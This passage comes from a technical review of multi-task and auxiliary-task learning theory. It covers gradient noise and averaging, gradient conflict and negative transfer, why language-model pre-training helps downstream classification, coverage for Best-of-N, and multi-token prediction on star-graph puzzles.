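The theory assumes that the student can represent the end task exactly, that the output weights are fixed in advance, that the learning rate is small and constant, and that the supply of labelled examples is unlimited. None of these assumptions holds for the citation task. The constant learning rate is the easiest to examine, because engineers usually lower the rate during training.

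As the learning rate goes to zero, the excess risk does too, with or without the auxiliary task. The absolute gain therefore disappears, but the relative gain can survive. *Asymptotic Analysis of Conditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that when the learning rate falls as a power of the number of steps, but more slowly than one over that number, the covariance of the final weights is proportional to the current rate and solves the same Lyapunov equation. The auxiliary task would then still remove up to 17% of the excess risk as that risk shrinks.

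When the weights are averaged over many steps, the covariance of the average is proportional to $H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}$, apart from a correction that *On Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2020) derives for constant learning rates. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) explains that such averaging reaches the lowest possible asymptotic variance, even with fairly large learning rates. In the linear network, the auxiliary weight cancels out of this covariance unless the correlation is exactly 1 or −1, so averaged training on the end task alone is as accurate as averaged joint training. This equal accuracy matches Wu and colleagues' capacity result, because the hidden layer has room for both tasks' coefficients, and it shows that the gain in the linear model came from the effect of gradient noise on SGD without averaging.

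Averaging does not remove the benefit in non-linear networks, where the labels of both tasks constrain the same hidden units. With equal weights and averaging, joint training halves the mean excess risk of the two tasks. Theories of shared representations describe this kind of gain.

Language model training is usually closer to the averaged case. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero consistently beat other schedules at data sizes suited to the model. They attribute this partly to averaging over more updates late in training, which reduces gradient noise. Any benefit of auxiliary tasks that depends on that noise remaining should therefore be small in such models. But where auxiliary tasks help training reach a good solution at all, as in the 900 runs, the benefit would not depend on the final learning rate.

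### Do conflicting gradients cause negative transfer?

An older and more common account of the training path concerns the direction of the gradients. Two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. *TRINITY* (2026), which trains a model to find video highlights, repeats the usual view that this conflict leads to negative transfer.

The view has a sound basis as far as training loss is concerned. A small step of joint training changes the end-task loss by about

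$$-\mu\big(\|g_{\text{end}}\|^2+\lambda\,g_{\text{end}}\cdot g_{\text{aux}}\big)$$

so a conflicting auxiliary gradient slows progress on the end task, and a strong enough one reverses it. Several training methods try to prevent this. PCGrad, for instance, removes from each task's gradient the component that points against another's.

But the formula describes one step on the training data, while negative transfer concerns test error after training. In the linear teacher-student model, gradient conflict does not reliably indicate negative transfer. Near the solution, the gradients on a single example are almost entirely label noise, so they conflict half the time even when the auxiliary task is helping. When the two tasks are identical, their average gradients never conflict, but an auxiliary weight of 2 still causes negative transfer.

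Sampling noise also produces gradient conflict in real models. *MorphAct* (2026) compared gradients from 65 robot tasks in a model that combines vision and language. In the vision-language part of the model, gradients from different tasks conflicted in 47.8% of comparisons, but gradients from separate batches of the same task conflicted in 38.9%. Counting conflicts between tasks without this baseline would greatly overestimate how much the tasks themselves conflict.

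Negative transfer can also occur without clear gradient conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), learning to predict electrical resistivity made hardness predictions worse, even though the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. An average that close to zero is not evidence of conflict, although the paper describes this as slight conflict because the value is negative.

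### Tests on image tasks

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether conflicting gradients predict harm to the end task. They used DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in six styles, such as paintings and quick sketches. They took a partly trained network, applied one joint training step, and compared the change in validation performance with the cosine between the gradients. The two were not strongly correlated, and some of the worst harm occurred when the gradients agreed closely. The results were similar when they replaced the auxiliary task with weight decay, which can pull against the end task and still limit overfitting.

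One step is a short test, but full training runs supported the same conclusion. With equal weights, 23 of 30 pairs of styles showed negative transfer. When the network learned all six styles jointly, accuracy fell by an average of 9.62% relative to separate training. PCGrad barely reduced the fall, to 9.32%. On quick sketches, accuracy was 73.0% with separate training, 50.8% with equal weights and 50.4% with PCGrad. Two methods that weight auxiliary tasks by how well their gradients agree with the end task's did worse than equal weights. AANG uses a similar rule, but with gradients from validation data. Pre-training on all the styles and then fine-tuning on each one raised accuracy by 1.07%.

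On a smaller data set of indoor scenes, where negative transfer was mild, some gradient-balancing methods did help, so the failure isn't universal.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that harm arises when the auxiliary data move the training distribution away from the end task's test data. Their evidence, a measure of the model's confidence on test images for two end tasks, is suggestive at best. Their method trains one copy of the network on the end task and another on the end and auxiliary tasks together, then periodically mixes the two copies' weights in whatever proportion scores best on validation data, so it doesn't need to diagnose the cause of the harm. It raised average performance on DomainNet by 2.00% over separate training.

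In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) ask more broadly whether anything measurable along the training path can predict which tasks will benefit. They compare jointly trained and single-task models at equal training loss. If gradient conflict did harm by stopping training too early, the two should perform about equally well on new data.

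They didn't. In one experiment, the end task was to classify 25,000 pictures of clothing. A second set of 25,000 pictures served as a helpful auxiliary task with its correct labels and as a harmful one with random labels. Differences in test accuracy appeared within a few passes through the data, when the training loss was still over a thousand times its final value. (Mueller and colleagues call this difference between two models a "generalization gap", which is yet another use of the term.)

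They then looked at three properties that earlier work had linked to test performance: the sharpness of the loss around the solution, the variance of gradients across examples, and the size of gradients early in training. None of the three separated the tasks that gained from those that lost. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes each, joint training clearly changed accuracy on seven of the tasks they report. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 8.8 points on four and rose by 3.5 to 3.9 points on three, but the solution became sharper for all seven. Gradient variance is the closest of the three properties to the noise in Milanesio and colleagues' theory. On a set of celebrity photographs, it rose both for the two tasks that joint training hurt and for the two that it helped.

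To test conflict itself, Mueller and colleagues trained each of three CIFAR-100 tasks with many random sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 auxiliary tasks. They measured conflict by the cosine between the end task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, where a lower cosine means more conflict.

| End task | Size of correlation with sharpness | Size of correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
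| Flowers | 0.59 | 0.18 (p = 0.34) |
| Vehicles | 0.83 | 0.21 (p = 0.27) |
| Fish | 0.73 | 0.76 (p < 0.001) |

More gradient conflict was associated with sharper solutions on all three tasks. Conflict had no clear relation to test accuracy for flowers and vehicles. For fish, the relation was strong, and accuracy was highest where the gradients agreed least, contrary to the common view.

This measure can fall as tasks are added, though, even when no two tasks conflict. If $k$ gradients have equal length and are all at right angles, the cosine between any one of them and their sum is $1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.71 with one auxiliary task and 0.22 with 19. The measured values ran from about 0.2 to 0.8, so they may largely reflect the number of auxiliary tasks. Fish may simply have benefited from having more auxiliary tasks. The experiment is good evidence that this popular measure doesn't predict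 test accuracy, but weaker evidence about conflict between particular pairs of tasks.

Changing the optimiser didn't produce support for the common view either. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad clearly affected only four tasks. It led to flatter solutions and a higher final training loss for all four, whether their accuracy rose or fell.

Most of this evidence comes from images, and every run by Mueller and colleagues used a constant learning rate. In their one language setting, RoBERTa on the GLUE tasks, joint training raised accuracy on RTE by about seven points, although the solution was, if anything, slightly sharper. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022), an earlier paper on language tasks, compared networks that have a separate head for each task with networks that answer every task by generating text. Gradient conflict and transfer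 were about the same in the two designs.

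## Why next-word prediction helps later tasks

Theories of gradients take the two losses as given and describe how they interact, so they don't explain why learning to predict words should help a model decide whether a film review is positive. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proposes that many classification tasks can be restated as word-prediction tasks.

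### Classification as sentence completion

A smiling emoticon is more likely after a positive review than after a negative one, so comparing the model's probabilities for ":)" and ":(" gives a crude classifier. Most reviews continue with an ordinary word such as "The", so the model gives both emoticons little probability. Adding the prompt "This movie is" after the review makes adjectives such as "good" and "boring" more likely. The citation task could use a similar prompt, such as "The authors cite this paper in order to", where the next words "extend" and "compare" would indicate different reasons for citing it.

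Let $p^*_s$ be the list of true probabilities of every possible next word after text $s$. A linear classifier gives each word $w$ a weight $v(w)$, multiplies the weights by the probabilities and adds up the results. Saunshi and colleagues call a task $(\tau, B)$-natural if some classifier of this kind, with no weight larger than $B$ in size, has an expected loss of at most $\tau$:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le B}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\big[\ell(v\cdot p^*_s,\, y)\big] \le \tau$$

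One suitable loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,v\cdot p^*_s)$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The number $B$ reflects how much the classifier has to amplify the probabilities. If the adjectives that match the review's sentiment are 20 percentage points more likely than the opposite ones, weights of 5 and −5 bring the hinge loss to zero. If the difference is one point, the weights must be 100 and −100 to do the same.

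A real model supplies its own probabilities $p_s$ instead of the true ones. Let $\epsilon$ be its excess pre-training loss, the amount by which its cross-entropy exceeds that of the true probabilities. With the model's probabilities as features, the best linear classifier has a loss of at most

$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

The proof takes the classifier $v$ that works on the true probabilities and applies it to the model's:

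1. The loss changes no faster than the score, so it rises on average by at most the root mean square of $v\cdot(p_s - p^*_s)$ over the task's texts.
2. Pre-training controls the average over the whole corpus, not over the task's texts. If every task text is at least $\gamma$ times as common in the corpus as in the task, the mean square over the task is at most $1/\gamma$ times the mean square over the corpus.
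3. For each text, $(v\cdot(p_s-p^*_s))^2$ is at most $B^2$ times the squared sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, that squared sum is at most twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p^*_s$ to $p_s$, whose average over the corpus is exactly $\epsilon$.

If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus, $\gamma$ is 0.001, because in the worst case all the excess loss falls on the reviews.

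### The bound at realistic losses

The table gives the term that the theorem adds to $\tau$ when $B = 5$.

| Excess pre-training loss $\epsilon$ | Added loss, $\gamma = 1$ | Added loss, $\gamma = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 71 |
| 0.008 | 0.63 | 20 |
| 0.0002 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 0.0000002 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

A classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1, so a bound above 1 on the hinge loss guarantees nothing. The error rate is never higher than the hinge loss, so the bound guarantees better accuracy than guessing on a balanced two-class task only when it is below 0.5.

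Nobody knows the true entropy of English, so $\epsilon$ can only be estimated for a real language model, but it can be computed for artificial text. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated sentences from a random grammar and trained a transformer with 235 million parameters to predict masked words, a task the proof also covers. The model came within 0.008 of the lowest possible loss. Even at that loss, and with a corpus made up entirely of task texts, the added term is 0.63.

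Saunshi and colleagues replace $\gamma$ with a larger coefficient, which is close to 1 when the model makes the same kinds of error on the task's texts as elsewhere. At an excess loss of 0.1, the bound is still 2.2. Prompts don't obviously make the bound useful either. They reduce $B$, but they also reduce $\gamma$, because a review followed by exactly "This movie is" is rarer in the corpus than the review alone.

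The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect better features from a lower pre-training loss, but no useful estimate of how much better. It also describes the best linear classifier one could train with unlimited labels, so it doesn't explain why pre-trained models need so few.

### Experiments with GPT-2

The assumption that tasks are natural has better support. Saunshi and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on classifying movie reviews by sentiment (SST) and news articles by topic (AG News, with four topics). The table shows accuracy in percent. In every row but the last, they froze the model and trained only a linear classifier.

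| Features | SST | SST with prompt | AG News | AG News with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body's output (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Average embedding of the predicted word (768 numbers) | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Random combinations of all word probabilities (768 numbers) | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
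| None frozen: the whole model fine-tuned | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

The next-word probabilities of 30 words are enough to classify sentiment with 83% accuracy. Adding the prompt usually improves accuracy, as the sentence-completion view predicts. Random combinations of the same probabilities do much worse, so the choice of words matters.

The average embedding comes from a second version of the theorem. GPT-2 stores a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for every word, and the features in the second row are the average of these embeddings, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In this version, $\epsilon$ is measured against the best model with the same embeddings, not against the true probabilities. But the theorem now requires that the task can be solved by a classifier whose word weights are a linear function of the embeddings. That is plausible if words with similar meanings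 have similar embeddings.

The body's raw output performs better than the features the theorem covers, and the theory doesn't explain why. Saunshi and colleagues show that the average embedding would be a linear function of the raw output if the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum were exactly quadratic in that output. On three data sets, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the average embedding's squared size unexplained. Even a perfect fit would show only that the raw output is at least as good as the average embedding.

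### Hidden causes of words

The definition of a natural task assumes that word probabilities reveal the label. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, start from a statistical assumption that would make this true. In its simplest form, once the label $y$ is known, the visible text $s$ carries no further information about the missing word $w$. Then

$$P(w\mid s) = \sum_y P(y\mid s)\,P(w\mid y)$$

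Suppose "delightful" fills the gap in 3% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones. A model that correctly gives it a probability of 2.5% must have put the chance of a positive review at 75%, because $0.75\times3\% + 0.25\times1\% = 2.5\%$. To predict the word well, the model has to work out the sentiment, and a linear layer can read the sentiment back out of the prediction. (With this one word, the classifier needs a weight of about 100, which makes the bound of Saunshi and colleagues very loose.)

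Lee and colleagues assume only that the input and the target predicted in pretraining are approximately independent, given the label and some additional latent variables, such as a review's topic. They prove that a linear layer on the learned representation then has a small error, even when the relation between input and label is complicated, and that training this layer takes far fewer labels than learning the task directly from the input.

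*Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) argues that the independence assumption rarely holds. In question answering, it would mean that the question gives no further information about the masked word once the answer is known. Adding latent variables makes the assumption more plausible, but the predictions then have to distinguish more combinations. With two sentiments and 50 topics, they have to distinguish up to 100 to guarantee that a linear layer can recover the sentiment.

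*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), also bases its theory on hidden variables. In *AANG*, Dery and colleagues cite it and the account by Saunshi and colleagues as two existing explanations of how auxiliary learning affects the end task. However, Xie, Liang and colleagues' theory concerns in-context learning rather than fine-tuning or joint training. In in-context learning, a model does a new task after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.

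In this theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a word from each. A language model must infer the concept from the words so far to predict the next word well. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian also provides evidence for the biography concept, so the language model continues "Marie Curie was" with a nationality.

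Prompts are odd documents, however. Biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and these improbable jumps can mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the misleading evidence loses out if, for every rival concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the right concept, $k$ is the number of words per example, and $\text{KL}_j$ is the average evidence the $j$-th word gives for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the misleading evidence from the start of each example and from the separator between examples. If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

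Suppose each word contributes 0.2 units of evidence and each example can mislead by 1 unit. Three-word examples contribute only 0.6 units, so they fail the condition. Ten-word examples contribute 2 units, for a net gain of 1 per example. After five of them, the odds against the rival concept have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. When some rivals are too similar to rule out, the excess error still falls roughly as $1/k$, because similar concepts give similar answers.

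Xie and colleagues tested the theory on about 10 million words of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all training documents shared one concept, when transitions between words were random, and when prompts used concepts missing from the training data. The last failure shows a limit of the theory, which explains only how a model recognises kinds of task that appeared in its training data. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, which the theorem doesn't address because it is about infinitely many examples.

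### Many words in place of many tasks

Theories of shared representations require diverse auxiliary tasks that together use every feature the end task needs. Pre-training a language model involves only one task, though the body may output 768 features or more. Zhao and colleagues point out that this task has about 30,000 classes, one for each word or word fragment, and that these classes can substitute for separate tasks.

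The last layer holds a vector $\alpha_w$ for each word $w$. Zhao and colleagues measure class diversity by $\tilde\nu$, the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_w \alpha_w\alpha_w^\top$. They also call it the smallest singular value of the last layer, but their formal definition is the square of that value. If $\tilde\nu$ is large, every direction in the features matters for predicting some words, so a body whose features lacked a direction would have a higher pre-training loss. The key assumption is that a single body is optimal for both word prediction and the end task.

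For a linear body that turns $d$ inputs into $r$ features, and with $\tilde\nu$ proportional to the size of the vocabulary, the excess risk is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{dr^2}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{r}{m}}$$

with $n$ pre-training examples and $m$ end-task examples. Without pre-training it is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. As in Du and colleagues' bound, the pre-training data pay for the body and the end-task labels pay only for a head.

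Because of its constants, this result is informative only about rates. The proof relates prediction errors to pre-training loss through a factor of $e^{-10q}$, where $q$ is at least the length of the vector of word scores passed to the softmax. To give one word out of 30,000 a probability of one half, that vector needs a length of about 10, which makes the factor smaller than $10^{-40}$. The pre-training term in the bound is inversely proportional to this factor. Zhao and colleagues also note that diversity does not easily explain why pre-training on the end task's own small set of texts works, as it did in Dery and colleagues' experiments.

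### Why better pre-trained models need fewer labels

In a bound of the form $n^{-a} + m^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of pre-training examples and $m$ is the number of examples of the new task, more pre-training data shrinks the first term but does not change the second. But in practice, larger pre-trained models can learn a new task from fewer examples. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) looks for conditions under which the exponent $b$ itself increases.

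They split the pre-trained model into a body and a head and insert a small trainable adapter between them. The end task is "caulkable" if some adapter fills the gap well enough:

$$f^* \approx g_{\text{head}}\circ g_{\text{adapter}}\circ g_{\text{body}}$$

For instance, if a model is pre-trained on photographs and the end task uses clip art, the adapter might only have to rotate and shift the clip-art features until they line up with those of photographs. That takes fewer examples than learning to recognise a bed from scratch.

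The complexity of the adapter determines the exponent. Suppose adapters with about $J$ parameters can approximate the right one to within $J^{-\beta}$, so that a larger $\beta$ means an easier adapter to learn. If small changes in the head's input cause at most proportionally small changes in its output, the expected squared error is of order

$$m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is 1/2, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples, leaving constants aside. At $\beta = 2$ the exponent is 4/5 and about 320 examples are enough. So if more pre-training leaves a simpler gap to fill, each end-task label goes further.

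The explanation depends mostly on that condition. Fukuchi and colleagues assume that the required adapter gets simpler as pre-training data grow, and they leave open how to train a model with this property. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 68 million parameters did best on clip art with a one-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. They saw a similar pattern when connecting image encoders of two sizes to a small language model. These results fit the assumption, but the experiments vary the size of the model, whereas the theory is about the amount of pre-training data. The experiments also don't measure how error falls with the number of end-task labels.

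### Equal loss, unequal performance

Liu, Xie and colleagues tested whether models with the same pre-training loss are equally useful, as they would be if only the loss mattered. They used text from three artificial sources: the random grammar, a hidden Markov model, and a language model restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities and could generate unlimited text, they could train models almost to the lowest possible loss without overfitting.

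Accuracy on end tasks kept rising after the pre-training loss had levelled off. Among models with nearly equal loss, larger ones did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three sources when the researchers froze the body of each model and trained only a linear layer. The researchers also trained a transformer with an extra objective meant to make its features worse without raising its loss, and evaluated a "look-up table", a hypothetical model whose features are the true word probabilities. The end tasks in the table below were to identify hidden symbols of the grammar.

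| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer with spoiled features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has a perfect loss but the worst features. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues, which guarantees good results from the true probabilities only on natural tasks, and these tasks don't seem very natural. But the ordinary transformer still solves them much better, so its features must contain useful information that can't be extracted linearly from its predictions. A bound that depends on a model only through $\epsilon$ can't explain this difference.

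Xie and colleagues had seen hints of the same thing. Their 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same validation loss of 1.33 but in-context accuracies of 81.2% and 84.7%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The evidence is clearer for an LSTM, which had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 95.8%.

Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, which they measure by the trace of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Text is never fully predictable, so gradient noise persists even at the lowest possible loss, where its covariance $\Sigma$ equals $H$. In the Lyapunov equation $HC + CH = \mu\Sigma$, this gives fluctuations $C$ of size $\mu/2$ in every direction in which the loss curves. Those fluctuations raise the average loss by

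$$\tfrac12\,\text{Tr}(HC) = \tfrac{\mu}{4}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

and SGD slowly drifts along the set of equally good solutions towards those where this cost is lower. Larger models have more solutions to choose from, and so can reach flatter ones.

It is harder to explain in general why flat solutions should transfer. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that they do for a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets in balanced strings. The flattest solution counts opening and closing brackets, as their end task requires, while sharper solutions achieve the same loss with random features. In their experiments on the grammar, the transformer with spoiled features had a trace of 19.3, against 8.0 for the ordinary one, and its accuracy on a third task was 5.5 points lower. This evidence is correlational and comes from simplified text. Mueller and colleagues found no relation between sharpness and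 the gains from joint training, though they measured the sharpness of the final solution, not of a pre-training loss.

Current language models have not reached the minimum loss on real text, and their losses still differ from one another. Among these models, a lower loss usually goes with better performance on end tasks.

### Coverage

Even when models have not reached the minimum loss, the one with the lower average loss can do worse on an end task that depends on rare successes. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) studies models that, after pre-training, are either improved by reinforcement learning or used with Best-of-N, which means generating $N$ answers and keeping the best. Both methods need the model to produce a good answer occasionally.

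For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, let $\pi$ be the distribution of the training data and $\hat\pi$ that of the model. The coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the data's answers whose probability under the model is at least $N$ times lower than under the data distribution, so a low value is good, despite the name. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data probability to the model probability, and it equals the excess pre-training loss summed over the whole answer.

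Suppose the answers in the data are always correct. Model A gives every correct answer 1/20 of its probability in the data. Model B matches the data exactly on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it gives correct answers only $e^{-20}$ of their probability in the data.

| | KL divergence | $\text{Cov}_{100}$ | Success with 1 answer | Success with best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 0% | 5% | 99% |
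| Model B | 2.0 | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does far better with a single attempt, but model A does better with 100 attempts, as $\text{Cov}_{100}$ predicts.

A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, since $\text{Cov}_N \le \text{KL}/\ln(N/e)$, but the guarantee is weak and gets weaker as answers get longer. If each word adds 0.01 to the divergence, a 1,000-word answer has a divergence of 10, and lowering the bound on $\text{Cov}_N$ to 10% would take about $e^{101}$ attempts.

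The main result of Chen, Huang and colleagues is that next-word prediction achieves good coverage sooner than the KL divergence suggests. The divergence grows with the length of the answers, but that growth alone does not increase the amount of data needed for good coverage. Coverage also improves faster for larger $N$. For example, suppose a coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average. After 500 tosses, there is a 61% chance that no heads have appeared, in which case the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the model fails to cover only 0.1% of outcomes.

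In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length. The divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted Best-of-N success better than the divergence did.

The theory assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that the data already contain good answers to the end task with reasonable probability. Whether the second assumption holds depends largely on the corpus, as does the coefficient $\gamma$ in Saunshi and colleagues' bound. Coverage cannot be computed for ordinary text because the true probabilities are unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore propose choosing among saved versions of a model by a tournament that uses measurable substitutes for coverage. On the graph task, the tournament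 picked versions that did better at Best-of-N than the version with the lowest KL divergence.

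## Auxiliary tasks that supply missing intermediate steps

A model pre-trained on a very wide range of text may still lack one step that an end task requires. An auxiliary task that teaches this step could turn almost certain failure into success. *Why is A+B Better Than B?* (Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea.

### Two tasks on one graph

Nguyen and colleagues model both tasks as routes through one directed graph. Each node can be thought of as a stage of partly finished work and each arrow as a single step. The right step depends on the goal. Their theory covers the case where neither task alone covers the whole end-task route but the two together do, which they call the joint-dominance regime. Joint training keeps "teacher-level accuracy" along the entire route, while training on only one task incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the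 stretch that task leaves uncovered.

Suppose the route has ten steps. End-task training teaches steps 1 to 6, and the auxiliary task teaches steps 5 to 10. The model gets a learned step right 99% of the time and guesses between two options on any other. If one wrong step ruins the answer and errors are independent, a route with $n$ steps, $u$ of them uncovered, succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{\,n-u}\times 0.5^{\,u}$$

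| Training | Uncovered steps | Chance of completing the route |
|---|---|---|
| End task alone | 7 to 10 | 5.9% |
| Auxiliary task alone | 1 to 4 | 5.9% |
| Both | None | 90% |

Each additional step that the auxiliary tasks don't cover halves the chance of success. The chance falls by less if the model can notice a mistake and go back, or if what it learned on the covered steps carries over to the others.

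Training on the end task can miss some of the task's own intermediate steps, for example when the training examples are shorter than the test examples. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that transformers can handle longer inputs on one task than they saw in training if they also train on longer inputs of a related task. For addition, the auxiliary tasks included adding digits without carrying and working out only the carries. Transfer was weaker when the model trained on only one of these, as joint coverage predicts.

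Intermediate steps can also be missing because the training data contain only answers. *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?* (2021) trains a network on a target algorithm whose intermediate steps are unavailable and, at the same time, on a second algorithm whose steps are available. The two algorithms share the part of the network that executes their common subroutine. Different auxiliary tasks can also supply different parts of a solution. In a reinforcement-learning example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two grid worlds each supply the solution to one subtask, and together these solutions completely solve a third grid world.

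The theory resembles the requirement that auxiliary tasks together use every feature the end task needs, but here the end task's own training also counts towards coverage. More end-task labels of the same kind shrink the benefit of variance reduction, but this theory predicts that the model won't learn a missing step from them if none of them contains it.

Nguyen and colleagues report that three studies confirm the theory. In the first, they trained GPT-2 on two algorithmic tasks that both rely on depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. In the second, they trained Qwen2.5 on two related mathematics tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In the third, they tested procedural reasoning across different representations. They conclude that an auxiliary task should share sub-skills with the end task, that the two tasks together should cover the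 intermediate steps, and that the starting model should be able to solve the auxiliary task.

The third criterion makes most sense for reinforcement learning. GRPO generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Supervised training provides the right answer, so a model can learn a task on which it initially scores zero.

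### Predicting several tokens at once

A model can also fail to learn an intermediate step when the training data contain everything needed to learn it, because gradient descent doesn't find it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for why ordinary next-token training fails on a puzzle.

In multi-token prediction, a shared body feeds $k$ heads. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on. Huang and colleagues average the $k$ losses, which gives every extra head an auxiliary weight of 1. After training, the model writes text with the first head alone, so predicting the later tokens is purely an auxiliary task. (Other systems also use the extra heads to generate text faster.)

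The puzzle is a star graph, in which several paths lead out from a start node and one of them reaches a given end node. The model sees the graph's arrows in shuffled order and must write out the path from the start node to the end node. Only the first move is difficult, because every later node has a single outgoing arrow. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes at each position, so it can predict most of the path by following arrows, without learning to choose the right first move. Bachmann and Nagarajan identified this problem in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) and called the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat.

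Huang and colleagues found that with two paths of five nodes, next-token training stayed at chance accuracy (50%) however much data they used. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

They then tried binary trees, in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so following the only arrow no longer works. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, so blocking the shortcut can't fully explain its advantage.

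### How the second target trains the first layer

Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with two layers, on star graphs with two paths of three nodes. In one of their examples, the arrows are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the end node is 0 and the start node is 3. The model receives them as ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
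| Node | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The right path is 3, 6, 0, and the difficult node is 6. The network can find it by working backwards from the end:

1. Layer 1 copies the previous node into each position. Position 10 receives 0, the end node, and position 4 receives 6.
2. At position 10, layer 2 searches for other places where 0 occurs. It finds positions 4 and 9, and a learned penalty excludes position 9.
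3. Layer 2 retrieves what layer 1 copied into position 4, which is 6.

Layer 2 is useless until layer 1 copies the previous node. At the start of training, layer 2 averages over all ten positions, so the next-token loss gives layer 1 only an imprecise signal. The second target, the end node, avoids this problem because it is always at position 9 and, in the simplified model, the second head reads layer 1 directly. The gradient from this target initially raises the score for attending one place back at a rate of 0.40 and lowers the scores for the eight positions in the arrow list at an average rate of about 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap between these scores keeps growing until layer 1 attends only to the previous node. The next-token loss can then teach layer 2 to match nodes.

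They also claim to prove that next-token training on the difficult node pushes layer 1 away from the previous node. The proof wrongly divides the average gradient of the right node's probability by a single typical probability, whereas the logarithmic loss requires dividing within each example before averaging. The correct calculation, over every order of the four arrows, gives a push of about 0.01 towards the previous node and a similar push towards the node two places back. The next-token signal from the difficult node is therefore about forty times weaker than the second target's and doesn't single out the right position. This fits the cleaner-gradient explanation but doesn't prove that next-token training must fail.

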